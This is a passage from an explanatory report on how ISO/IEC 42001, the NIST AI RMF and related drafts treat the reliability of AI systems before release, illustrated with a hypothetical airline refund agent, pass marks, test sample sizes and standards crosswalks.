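| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Documented checks, with criteria for using them | The airline or its supplier | The test plan, and the results if the plan called for tests |
| Deployment (A.6.2.5) | A deployment plan, and appropriate requirements met before release | The airline or its supplier | The plan and the evidence that the agent met the requirements |
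| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Documentation for each group that needs it | The airline or its supplier | The list of groups and what each received |

The last four rows apply only if the airline has adopted those controls.

**Context.** ISO/IEC defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, obligatory or "generally implied", which means customary, so correct refunds are a requirement of the passengers even if nobody has written it down. But Clause 4.2 leaves the airline to determine which of its passengers' requirements it will address through the management system. The airline must also determine its own role. If it bought the agent, it may be a customer or deployer rather than a developer, and its role can affect which controls apply and how far. Only the scope has to be in writing at this stage, so an auditor may have to ask in an interview why the airline included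 or excluded refunds.

**Risk assessment.** The airline first sets criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then works out the consequences of each risk for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates a realistic likelihood where it can, and compares the result with its criteria. Clause 6.1.2 requires this comparison but lets the airline choose the limits. If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and early trials suggest that 2% would be wrong, 20 passengers a day would get the wrong amount. An airline with a limit of five a day would have to treat that risk.

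The same clause requires an assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the organisation repeats it. This is the closest the clauses come to requiring reliability, and it applies to the assessment rather than the agent.

**Impact assessment.** Clause 6.1.2 requires the airline to identify risks that could help it achieve its AI objectives or prevent it from doing so. If its only objective for the agent is to shorten telephone queues, its assessors could miss wrong refunds. The impact assessment partly closes this gap, because the airline must determine how the agent's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people, then consider the results in its risk assessment. Foreseeable misuse would include a passenger persuading the agent to refund a non-refundable fare. Annex B suggests recording predictable failures and what the organisation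 has done about them. It also suggests examining financial consequences and considering the needs of groups such as children and elderly people.

Clause 6.1.4 comes after the clause on risk treatment, but the clauses don't have to be carried out in order, and it would make sense for the airline to do this work earlier.

**Risk treatment.** The airline now picks its controls. It might require human approval for refunds above €500, run a test before every release, and compare each night's refunds with the fare rules. The nightly comparison isn't in Annex A, so the airline would list it in the Statement of Applicability as its own addition. The airline could leave out A.6.2.4, the control on verification and validation, if its risk assessment showed no need for it. But if it had rated wrong refunds as unacceptable, it would struggle to defend that omission, because Clause 6.1.3 requires it to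 determine every control its chosen treatment needs.

Treatment rarely removes the whole risk. A manager whom the airline has designated must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

**Requirements.** "Correct refunds" is too vague to test. A useful specification would require the agent to pay the amount due under the fare rules, once only, to the card that paid for the ticket. A.6.2.2 requires the airline to specify and document requirements for a new system or a material enhancement, but doesn't specify how precise they must be. Clause 6.2 requires AI objectives to be measurable only "if practicable". Refunds clearly can be measured, so an airline with an objective on refunds would find it hard to justify not setting a numerical target.

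**Verification and validation.** A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document verification and validation measures and "specify criteria for their use". Taken literally, these are criteria for using the tests, such as when to run them, and not a score that the agent has to reach. On that reading, an airline could follow the control with a thorough test plan in which no result counted as a failure. The guidance in Annex B addresses this gap by recommending that the organisation document evaluation criteria, which can include acceptable error rates, and evaluate the system against them. It also suggests considering how well the test data represent the intended use.

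**Deployment.** A.6.2.5 protects the passenger more, because it requires the airline to ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". It is the only control in this sequence that makes release depend on a result. The airline decides which requirements are "appropriate", though Annex B suggests tests to pass, performance figures to reach, user testing and management sign-offs. Annex B also warns that organisations often develop a system in one environment and run it in another. A refund agent that worked with a dummy payment system might behave differently with the real one, which can time out after the money has left.

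Under A.6.2.7, the airline determines what technical documentation about the agent each group needs, such as users, partners or supervisory authorities, and provides it. Annex B suggests covering acceptable error rates, reliability, robustness, test records and a plan for failures, such as returning to an earlier version. The airline might decide that a regulator needs the refund error rate but passengers don't, and a passenger can't use the standard to demand it.

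If the airline bought its agent, the supplier may have done most of the specification and testing. Clause 8.1 still requires the airline to control outside products relevant to its management system. If it has adopted A.10.3, it also needs a process for checking that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI. An auditor could reasonably ask what evidence the airline obtained before it let the agent handle money. The standard doesn't prescribe a test report, so the airline might have only a contract and the supplier's own documentation.

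### A pass mark of 60%

Suppose the airline sets its release criterion at 60% correct refunds, records its reasons, measures 62% in a test and deploys the agent. At 1,000 refunds a day, about 380 would be wrong. Could an auditor find a nonconformity, which ISO/IEC defines as the non-fulfilment of a requirement?

The airline's reliability figure alone is not enough to show nonconformity, because no clause or control sets a minimum and the airline has met the criterion it documented. Even Annex B leaves acceptable error rates to the organisation.

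There is good reason not to set a universal minimum, because one high enough for an agent that pays out money by itself would rule out harmless uses. If the agent only drafts refunds and a clerk who catches 99% of errors checks each one, wrong refunds fall from 380 a day to about four. A criterion of 60% may then be sensible, provided that the clerks have time to check every draft.

For an agent that does pay out money by itself, the auditor would have to compare the 60% with the airline's other documents. There are several possible grounds for a finding:

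- The airline rated wrong refunds as "unlikely" while planning for up to 40% of them. Clause 6.1.2 requires a realistic likelihood where one is applicable, so this is probably the easiest nonconformity to establish.
- The remaining risk exceeds the airline's own limit, and no designated manager accepted it. A project team can record excellent reasons for a 60% criterion without having the authority to approve the risk.
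- The assessment covers the cost to the airline and omits the passengers. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4 both require the airline to consider consequences for individuals.
- The law or the ticket contract entitles passengers to the money. The airline's AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and its AI objectives must take them into account.

The conflict with passengers' legal rights matters most, but an objective can "take into account" a requirement without satisfying it. The airline might also argue that its legal department, not its AI management system, handles refund rights. The auditor would have a stronger case under A.6.2.5, if the airline has adopted it. A legal duty to pay the right refund is surely an "appropriate" requirement for a refund agent, and an agent that fails 38% of the time hasn't met it. This argument seems sound, but the standard has no test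 for what is appropriate, and another auditor might accept the airline's choice.

The audit concerns the management system, and its criteria are the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and those the airline has set for its own system. A wrong refund doesn't by itself show a breach of either set, so an auditor still needs to consult the documents. This applies even though correctness is a generally implied requirement, since everyone expects refunds to be correct, and each wrong refund fails to fulfil it.

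A firm can therefore conform to ISO/IEC 42001 with a 60% criterion if its documents are accurate and consistent. It would need to have estimated the failures honestly, considered the people affected, set a high tolerance for error and obtained a manager's approval, without breaking any legal duty. This is more plausible for goodwill vouchers, where nobody has a right to a particular sum, than for refunds.

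The airline might also have arrived at 60% by lowering a stricter criterion. If the original figure was 90% and the agent scored 62%, Annex B would recommend that the airline reconsider or manage the shortcomings, and it may reconsider the performance requirements themselves. The airline could therefore lower the pass mark after a failed test and still follow the guidance. But it has to control changes to the documents its management system requires, so an auditor who asked for earlier versions might well find the 90% figure. The airline would also have to reassess the risk if the change was significant, and a rise in tolerated errors from 10% to 40% surely is.

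A.6.2.4 also sets no sample size for the test, although Clause 9.1, on monitoring and measurement, requires methods that ensure valid results "as applicable". If the 62% came from 31 correct refunds in 50 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%, so the agent's true success rate could easily be below the criterion. An auditor could ask why the airline thought 50 trials were enough, but would have a stronger case if the airline's own test plan had called for more.

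### The companion standards

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require an organisation to follow the companion standards on risk, impact assessment, life cycle, quality or robustness. Notes, guidance and the bibliography mention most of them, but the only other document that forms part of the requirements is the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. An organisation can still bind itself to a companion standard through its own procedures. If an airline's procedures call for risk assessments according to a particular standard, for example, an auditor can check whether the airline follows those procedures.

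ISO/IEC 42001 cites the vocabulary by date, so only the 2022 edition applies. ISO is drafting an amendment to the vocabulary that covers generative AI, but the new terms won't automatically become part of ISO/IEC 42001 when the amendment is finished.

| Standard | Subject | What it could add for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | A way to organise the assessment of wrong refunds |
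| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | More detail on working out what errors do to passengers |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life-cycle processes | A description of the stages from specification to retirement |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | Terms for specifying correctness and robustness |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Methods for checking whether performance holds when inputs change |

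The notes to Clause 6.1.1 refer to ISO/IEC 23894, including for advice on how much risk an organisation is willing to retain. This guidance, published in February 2023 and still current, covers how to build AI risk management into an organisation's ordinary activities (ISO/IEC, 2023). Any organisation can adapt it to its own circumstances, so the airline still has to choose its own limit for wrong refunds.

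Dhiman describes ISO/IEC 42005 as elaborating the impact assessment that Clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but it isn't in that standard's bibliography. ISO/IEC 42001 lists ISO/IEC 5338 as further reading in its guidance on system requirements. An airline with an established way of developing software may not need ISO/IEC 5338, since Annex B allows an organisation to define its own life-cycle stages.

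The quality model is the most useful of the five for writing a reliability requirement. It provides consistent terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating the quality of AI systems, and a list for checking whether requirements are complete (ISO/IEC, 2023). It classifies the properties differently from some of the other vocabularies. A draft of the model made robustness part of reliability (ISO/IEC, 2022), and arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary by a software-architecture project, groups them the same way. "Correct refunds" would come under functional correctness, a separate heading that means giving correct results with the precision the user needs.

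The draft also says AI needs its own treatment of correctness because a certain error rate is normal in systems based on probabilistic machine learning. Developers therefore have to measure both correct and incorrect results carefully. Robustness means keeping that level of correctness when inputs are unfamiliar, biased, invalid or hostile, or when something outside interferes. The airline could turn this into two requirements, though it would have to choose the figures itself. One would set the share of ordinary refunds that must be right, and the other would set how far that share may fall when passengers write in fragments or try to trick the agent.

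A second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 will soon change this model. ISO lists the new edition as a draft on which voting has closed, while arc42 already calls it a final draft. The 2023 edition applies until ISO publishes the new one.

The 24029 series is more technical. Its first part surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and Annex B mentions it in a note to the guidance on verification and validation. The second part covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves as it should for every input in a defined range, including inputs no tester thought to try. Someone has to define that range first, which is much easier for sensor readings than for passengers' messages about cancelled flights. For the refund agent, the airline will probably have to rely on repeated tests with reworded requests.

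ISO/IEC is drafting a technical specification that may be more suitable, 42119-3, on the verification and validation of AI systems through formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It covers the interaction between a system's AI and non-AI components. This matters for refunds because the payment software can send a refund twice even if the agent calculated the right amount.

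## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks for on reliability

In Measure 2.5, NIST asks organisations to show, before release, that an AI system is valid and reliable. This outcome concerns the system itself, so it is closer to what people who rely on the system want to know than anything in the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. But NIST sets no minimum level of validity or reliability, and nobody is responsible for checking whether an organisation has achieved the outcome.

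### "Valid and reliable" and its trade-offs

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) treats validity, reliability, accuracy and robustness under one heading. After giving the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, NIST adds that reliability is a goal for the "overall correctness" of a system's operation under expected conditions, over a period that can include its whole life. On this reading, a wrong refund is a failure even if the airline's specification mentions only response times.

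NIST expects a robust system to perform steadily and also to limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. If the airline's agent gets a request in a language it handles badly, passing the request to a clerk would count towards its robustness.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose one agent gets 98% of clearly written refund requests right but only 80% of those written in fragments, while another gets 95% and 93%. The first agent scores higher on a test set of clearly written requests. But if 30% of real passengers write in fragments, it gets 92.6% right overall and the second gets 94.4%. The second agent is better whenever fragments make up more than about 19% of requests. NIST asks for accuracy to be measured on test sets that represent expected use, and suggests breaking the results down by type of data. A breakdown would also reveal an agent that fails only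 on bookings with infants.

Reliability also involves trade-offs with the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST's examples include privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and accurate models that are hard to interpret. The airline might hide passengers' payment histories from the agent to protect their privacy, and find that the agent then sends more refunds to the wrong card. The airline can measure the size of this effect, but it still has to decide how much accuracy the privacy is worth. NIST says that decision depends on the values at stake and needs to be transparent and justifiable.

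This is slightly at odds with NIST's claim that validity and reliability are necessary for trustworthiness. The airline may give up some accuracy for privacy, but presumably not so much that the agent stops being valid for its purpose. NIST leaves that limit to human judgement, along with the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values".

### Eight outcomes before release

Eight of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories lead fairly directly to a decision on whether a system is reliable enough to release. The order below suits an airline deciding whether to let its agent issue refunds, though NIST doesn't prescribe one.

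| Subcategory | Outcome | Evidence that would satisfy it | What the airline decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | The organisation has set and documented its risk tolerance | An approved limit, such as five wrong refunds a day | The limit |
| Measure 1.1 | It has chosen metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and recorded what it will not or cannot measure | A metric for each major risk, and a list of gaps | Which risks come first and which gaps to accept |
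| Measure 2.1 | It has documented its test sets, metrics and tools | The test requests, correct answers, scoring rules and software versions | How much detail to keep |
| Measure 2.3 | It has measured performance in conditions similar to those of use | Results on real requests with a realistic payment system | How similar the conditions must be |
| Measure 2.5 | It has shown that the system is valid and reliable, and documented how far the results generalise | Results for each requirement, with margins of error and a list of untested conditions | The requirements and the pass mark |
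| Measure 2.6 | It has shown that the system is safe, stays within the risk tolerance and can fail safely | Tests with forced faults and with requests beyond the agent's competence | What counts as harm and as a safe failure |
| Measure 2.13 | It has evaluated whether its metrics and testing processes work | A comparison of test scores with a supervised trial | What to do if they disagree |
| Manage 1.1 | It has determined whether the system achieves its purposes and should go ahead | A dated decision with reasons | Whether to release |

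NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It tells organisations to follow any limits that laws or their industry already set, and otherwise to "define reasonable risk tolerance". The airline's limit of five wrong refunds a day would do for Map 1.5, but it isn't a very good limit because it ignores how large the errors are. NIST treats risk as a combination of probability and magnitude, so five refunds that are each €2 short pose much less risk than five that are each €2,000 short. A second limit on the size of errors would help.

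Knowing how well the airline's clerks perform would also help. NIST says risk management needs some human baseline for AI that replaces or supports human work, though it admits this is hard to construct because people and AI systems do tasks differently. If clerks get ten refunds in 1,000 wrong, a limit of five means the AI must do better than they do. NIST also says its framework may not yet be easy to apply where organisations can't decide how much risk to tolerate.

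Measure 1.1 is unusual in calling for organisations to document the characteristics that they cannot or "will not" measure. The airline, for example, may have no way to test the agent on a day when volcanic ash closes half of Europe's airports and refund requests rise fiftyfold. Documenting that gap gives managers a chance to switch the agent off on such a day. But because the wording also covers characteristics an organisation chooses not to measure, the airline could satisfy Measure 1.1 by recording that it has chosen not to measure reliability. It would then have no reliability measurements to help it satisfy Measure 2.5.

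The documentation that Measure 2.1 calls for lets other people find mistakes in a test. Outside researchers could find the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks only because they could see the tasks and the answers. If an airline kept only the final score from its own test, other people could not find such errors.

For Measure 2.3, the airline could run the agent on last month's refund requests, with the passengers' original spelling, and connect it to a copy of the payment system that sometimes responds slowly. Testers can go further and observe people using the system, as NIST (2025) does in its ARIA programme, which field-tests generative AI applications in realistic settings. But Measure 2.3 also allows qualitative measurement, so the airline could satisfy it by having a panel of clerks read some transcripts and write up their impressions, which would be weak evidence of reliability for an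 agent that handles money.

Measure 2.5 applies to "the AI system to be deployed", so a supplier's score for the underlying model is not enough. The airline will release that model with its own instructions, tools and fare rules. The subcategory doesn't specify how much testing is needed to demonstrate reliability, but NIST's introduction to the Measure function calls for measures of uncertainty, from which the airline can work out a sample size.

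If the agent will pay 1,000 refunds a day with no clerk to check them, a limit of five errors a day means an error rate of 0.5%. An agent with exactly that rate would get through 200 random requests without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37), so passing such a test is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, the airline needs to test 598 requests without a mistake, because 598 is the smallest n for which 0.995^n is under 0.05. If the agent makes one mistake, the test needs roughly 950 requests. The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the agent will receive, so a result from January may not hold in the summer holidays. The second half of Measure 2.5, on the limits of generalisation, therefore matters as much as the first.

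Of the eight, only Measure 2.6 involves comparing a result with a limit, because the remaining risk must not exceed the risk tolerance the organisation set under Map 1.5. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and a clerk who checks its work catches 80% of the errors. Four wrong refunds a day get through, which is within the limit. If the clerk gets tired and catches only 70%, six get through, which exceeds it. The airline would therefore have to test the agent and the clerk together over a full shift.

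Measure 2.6 is about safety. NIST's definition of safety covers danger to property as well as to life and health, so it arguably covers passengers' money lost to a wrong refund. Even if it doesn't, the requirement to fail safely is useful. The airline's testers could cut the connection to the payment system just after a payment leaves and see whether the agent checks the account, calls a clerk or pays again. They could also ask it about a fare type that its instructions don't cover. An agent that stops and hands over to a clerk has failed safely, even though it hasn't completed the task.

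The airline could check how well its tests work, as Measure 2.13 requires, by having the agent draft refunds for two weeks while clerks make the payments. If the agent scored 99.5% on the test set but clerks had to correct 3% of its drafts, the test set is too easy or the answer key is wrong. The comparison adds little work because the clerks are already handling the refunds.

Under Manage 1.1, the organisation uses this evidence to judge whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. An agent can achieve its purpose and still be unfit for release, for example if it issues correct refunds but leaks card numbers. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for such decisions. If a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, NIST says that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner"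 until the organisation can manage the risk. But for most systems, including a mediocre refund agent, the organisation itself decides what risk is unacceptable.

### An outcome that nobody checks

To achieve NIST's Measure 2.5, an organisation must have an AI system that works, whereas the similar verification and validation control in ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4, only requires it to define and document how it will test the system. An airline with an excellent test plan and a bad AI agent would therefore satisfy A.6.2.4 but fail Measure 2.5.

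The airline's agent, which gets 62% of refunds right against a pass mark of 60%, shows the difference. An ISO auditor has to look for a conflict between the airline's documents, or argue about which requirements are "appropriate". A critic using the AI RMF could object more directly that the agent isn't valid, because it is meant to pay passengers what they are due and fails to do so 38% of the time. The airline could not easily defend itself by saying that it set the requirement at 60%, because under Map 1.1 it also has to understand the laws, norms and user expectations that apply to its system.

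The critic's argument is better, but it has no procedural effect. The AI RMF provides a basis for judging the agent, but no auditor examines the airline under it, and no rule requires the airline to correct a shortfall. NIST says that organisations may select from the categories and subcategories, and that the actions in them "do not constitute a checklist". An airline may even leave out Measure 2.5 and use the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 does provide for an auditor, but that auditor doesn't have to judge the agent.

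NIST's Measure 1.3 encourages some independence by calling for regular assessments that involve outside assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. An expert from another department would qualify. This is better than having developers assess their own work, but the expert may well report to the same manager and face the same launch deadline as the developers.

Adopting the AI RMF does not by itself subject an organisation to outside checks, but someone with power over the organisation, such as a customer or regulator, can add them. A customer can write the framework's outcomes into a contract and ask for test results, and a regulator can send examiners. In US banking, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gives its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge.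 A bank that uses an AI agent for payments can therefore expect examiners to ask about it.

There is little evidence on whether using the AI RMF makes systems more reliable. NIST wrote in 2023 that it would later evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including ways to measure improvements in trustworthiness. In the meantime, it encourages organisations to evaluate whether the framework has helped them.

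### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST's subcategories require test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) but don't explain how to design it. NIST's announcement of 7 August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, introduces a draft method for designing TEVV, numbered NIST AI 200-2. An organisation uses the method to produce a "TEVV-Athlon", an assessment made for its own system and purposes. The system goes through a set of Events. Together, the Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

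The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists by name. NIST's draft constructs an example TEVV-Athlon to illustrate them and gives practical guidance on running one. For the refund agent, an airline might apply the stages as follows:

1. *Articulate and organize.* The airline writes down what it needs to know, such as whether the agent pays the right sum when passengers use their own words and the payment system is slow.
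2. *Define and construct.* It settles what to measure and builds the assessment. One Block might concern correct amounts and another double payments. The Events could be a run through 1,000 past requests and a session in which staff pose as angry passengers. The Tools could include software that simulates timeouts and a script that compares each payment with the fare rules.
3. *Apply and measure.* It runs the Events and collects the data.
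4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It works out what the data mean for its decision. If the agent got 996 of the 1,000 past requests right but paid twice in 3 of 40 timeouts, the airline has fairly good evidence about ordinary days and a strong reason to fix the payment step before release.

A single average would have hidden the double payments. Over all 1,040 trials the agent was right 99.3% of the time.

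The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. If the airline's developers know the 1,000 requests, they can adjust the agent until it passes them without making it any better at new ones. According to Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, NIST recommends combining benchmarks with several other kinds of evaluation and with real-world testing.

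Marks welcomes the absence of a standard list of tests. In his experience, organisations become very good at proving they completed an assessment, but less good at knowing whether they assessed the right risk. He would ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions or limitations affected the results and what they left untested. These questions are useful to a buyer because a supplier's high benchmark score may not be relevant to the buyer's own use.

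This flexibility has a drawback that Marks gives less weight to. Two suppliers could each design a TEVV-Athlon for a refund agent in good faith and produce results that the airline can't compare, and a less honest supplier could pick Events that its product handles well. The airline can avoid both problems by designing the assessment itself and running every candidate through it, though small companies may not have the staff for that. Even a well-designed TEVV-Athlon only supplies evidence for Measure 2.3 and Measure 2.5, so the organisation still has to decide what result is good enough.

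The method isn't final. NIST published it as an initial public draft and took comments until 6 October 2026, including on whether its definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation are right. That NIST should still be asking about such basic terms, more than three years after building them into the AI RMF, suggests how young the field is. Other NIST work on testing is at a similar stage:

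- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a separate draft, NIST AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST says there that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".
- NIST is also preparing a proposal for a formal standard on TEVV, which it will hand to a standards body. The proposal was still an outline in July 2026, and NIST says it won't focus on specific test methods. In that outline NIST accepts that some characteristics may be testable in theory but infeasible to test in practice.
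- NIST has begun to grade models itself. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, its AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to measure performance in selected areas. Data that developers haven't seen should make the grades harder to game. But a grade for a model can't tell the airline how an agent built on it will behave with the airline's own fare rules and payment system.

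### False output from generative AI

The AI RMF dates from January 2023, when few organisations had put language models in front of customers. NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 adds the failure those models are best known for, which NIST calls "confabulation". A system confabulates when it presents false content confidently, departs from the user's input, or contradicts its own earlier output. NIST describes this as a natural result of how generative models work, since they produce text that is statistically likely given their training data, which can still be false. Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a rule on bereavement discounts, is a typical case.

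The Profile attaches suggested actions to the subcategories of the AI RMF. Several of them make the evidence for reliability more specific:

- Compare output with data known to be correct, and use more than one method of evaluation.
- Check the sources and citations that the system gives, both before release and during use.
- Avoid drawing conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal assessments.
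- Set minimum thresholds for performance and review them as part of the decision to approve deployment.

NIST's most important suggestion for reliability is that organisations set a pass mark before deciding whether to release a system. Measure 2.5 doesn't include one. NIST doesn't suggest a figure either, and organisations are free to ignore the advice.

An agent's confabulation rate measures only part of its reliability. If the refund agent tells a passenger that the money is on its way when it has paid nothing, it has confabulated. If it pays twice and accurately reports both payments, it has said nothing false, but the airline has still overpaid. Checking only the agent's text for false statements would miss the second error, so the airline also needs to check the payment records.

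### The revision and the critical-infrastructure profile

NIST has not yet released its revised AI RMF, so version 1.0 is still the current text. On its AI programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, NIST invites comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft and does not mention a revised framework.

In its AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove several subjects, including diversity and misinformation, but none of them appears in the eight subcategories above. Diversity appears most plainly in Govern 3, on the workforce, and in Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Removing those passages could indirectly affect reliability, since a team in which nobody speaks Portuguese may not think to test the agent in Portuguese. But the requirement to test under conditions similar to those of use would remain. The Generative AI Profile also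 treats misinformation separately from confabulation, so the instruction to remove misinformation is not a reason to remove confabulation.

NIST uses version numbers such as 1.1 for minor revisions and 2.0 for a major one, so the new number will give readers a rough indication of how much has changed. Separately from the White House's instruction, NIST had planned a formal review with outside experts by 2028.

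More demanding guidance on reliability may come from a planned profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. In *Concept Note*, a two-page outline NIST published in April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) write that the profile will address this sector's need for "deterministic behavior, explainability, graceful degradation, and fail-safe operation". Deterministic behaviour means the same input always produces the same output, and graceful degradation means a system under strain gets worse gradually instead of collapsing.

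Determinism would make an agent easier to test, because one run of a task would show what every later run would do. It wouldn't make the agent correct, and it is hard to get from a language model, whose results can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero. Some of Sheh and Stanley's examples put the determinism outside the AI, in robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers. These can presumably bring a machine to a safe state whatever its AI does. Similarly, the airline could add a few lines of ordinary software that block any refund larger than the price of the ticket.

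The note also mentions systems with "verifiable performance guarantees" and plant monitors that watch for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified them. Both go beyond Measure 2.5. However, they are only examples of what infrastructure operators might use, and NIST is still collecting input for the profile. Like the framework, the profile will be voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding.

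## Matching reliability requirements to the two documents

A crosswalk pairs items in ISO/IEC 42001 with items in the AI RMF. If an airline has built its AI management system around ISO/IEC 42001 and a customer asks whether it also follows the AI RMF, staff can use a crosswalk to quickly find which existing records are relevant. They still have to judge whether those records are enough, and for reliability they often aren't.

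### How people make a crosswalk

NIST has a method for mapping one document to another, though it wrote the method for cybersecurity and privacy rather than AI. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) ask the person making the mapping to write down who will use it and why, and to choose a style of relationship, before judging how each pair of items is related and giving a reason. They also recommend showing a sample to other experts early, since one person's judgement may be biased or inconsistent.

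The style determines what an entry asserts. In the simplest style, which they call a "concept crosswalk", an entry asserts only that two items are related. The items might be equivalent, or one might help to achieve the other, or they might just overlap. A more informative style records that one item supports another, and can add how:

- *Integral to*: nobody can achieve the supported item without the supporting one.
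- *Example of*: the supporting item is one way to achieve the other, but there are alternatives.
- *Precedes*: the supporting item has to come first.

Another style of mapping borrows from set theory. An item can equal another, contain it, fall within it or overlap with it, and the mapper states whether the judgement concerns wording, meaning or results. For example, two NIST frameworks have almost the same sentence about credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences overlap in wording, and they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people. A detailed mapping becomes a plain crosswalk if the relationships are deleted, but adding relationships to a plain crosswalk means judging every pair again.

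Crosswalks can also be much larger. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), a framework for intelligent transport systems, breaks ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU's AI Act into 154 items. It codes the items under a fixed protocol, identifies overlaps and merges the items into 12 controls, each linked to its sources. It also lists 20 pieces of evidence to support the controls. Each control covers about a dozen items on average, so some detail is lost. The 154 items also include only 62 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories.

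Matching requirements to the two documents takes judgement, even when software does it. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used five AI models to compare nine pairs of AI safety documents on 15 activities, and the results depended on which model was used. The study used only Japanese prompts and calls for a larger check by human experts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, the differences between models are a good reason to treat a pairing as an opinion.

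### The crosswalk on NIST's site

The best-known table of this kind for the two documents is on NIST's website, but Microsoft supplied it, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. NIST checks that the crosswalks it lists accurately reflect the AI RMF. It says that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses the other document or that either document comprehensively covers the other.

The crosswalk that NIST hosts has the full text of each AI RMF subcategory on one side and clause numbers and titles from ISO/IEC 42001 on the other. There is no column for the strength of a match or the reason for it, so it is a concept crosswalk in the sense above. A reader who wants to check a pairing has to buy the standard. These are the rows that matter most for reliability:

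| AI RMF outcome | Paired items in ISO/IEC 42001 | Notable omission |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: risk tolerance | 6.1.1 | Comparing risks with the limit (6.1.2) and accepting what remains (6.1.3) |
| Measure 2.3: performance in conditions like those of use | B.6.2.6 (operation and monitoring), B.7.4 (data quality) | Verification and validation (B.6.2.4) |
| Measure 2.5: valid and reliable | B.6.2.4 (verification and validation), B.6.2.5 (deployment), B.6.2.7 (technical documentation), B.8.2 (information for users) | System requirements (B.6.2.2), which settle what counts as a failure |
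| Measure 2.6: safe, and able to fail safely | 8.2, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 (event logs) | Accepting the remaining risk (6.1.3) |
| Measure 2.7: secure and resilient | B.2.3, B.3.2, B.5.2, B.6.1.2, B.6.2.3, B.7.2, B.9.3 | Both testing and monitoring |
| Measure 4.2: performing consistently as intended | 9.1, 9.2.1, B.8.2, B.8.3 | Operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6) |
| Manage 1.1: whether to go ahead | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.4 (listed twice), B.9.2, B.9.3, B.9.4 | Deployment (B.6.2.5) |

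The row for Measure 2.3 could do harm if an airline followed it literally. Staff would check the quality of their data and then monitor the agent in service, so they would first measure its performance under realistic conditions when it was already serving paying passengers. Monitoring also differs from measurement, since ISO/IEC (2023) defines monitoring as determining the status of something and measurement as determining a value.

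Measure 2.7 has seven pairings, more than any other row in the table, but none involves testing or monitoring the system. An airline could work through all seven, covering its policies, staff roles, impact assessment, objectives, design documents and data, without anyone trying to trick the agent into paying a refund. Map 1.5 has too few pairings. Clause 6.1.1 is a sensible match because its notes cover how much risk an organisation is willing to retain, but a limit has no effect until somebody compares a risk with it, which happens under Clause 6.1.2.

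Other faults look like slips. Manage 1.1, on whether deployment should proceed, lists the guidance on verification and validation twice. One of the two entries was probably meant to be B.6.2.5, the guidance on deployment, which is missing. The guidance on communicating incidents, B.8.4, appears beside Measure 2.1, on documenting tests, but not beside Manage 4.3, which also covers communicating incidents. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different pairings, and one row labels the guidance on AI policy "Customers".

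The crosswalk uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, but the items on reliability kept their numbers and titles in the published standard, which limits the effect of using the draft. An update would have a precedent. In August 2025 INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology, revised the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 23894, which had also been based on a final draft.

A more serious problem is that all the pairings for Measure 2.5 are with the guidance in Annex B, not the controls with the same numbers in Annex A. B.6.2.4 looks like a close match partly because it recommends criteria such as acceptable error rates, which control A.6.2.4 doesn't mention. AI Verify Foundation (2024), which maintains a testing framework from Singapore, cites Annex A in its own crosswalk to the standard, pairing its reproducibility and robustness checks with controls in group A.6. That crosswalk at least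 shows which text binds a certified organisation, but it also doesn't state how strong each match is.

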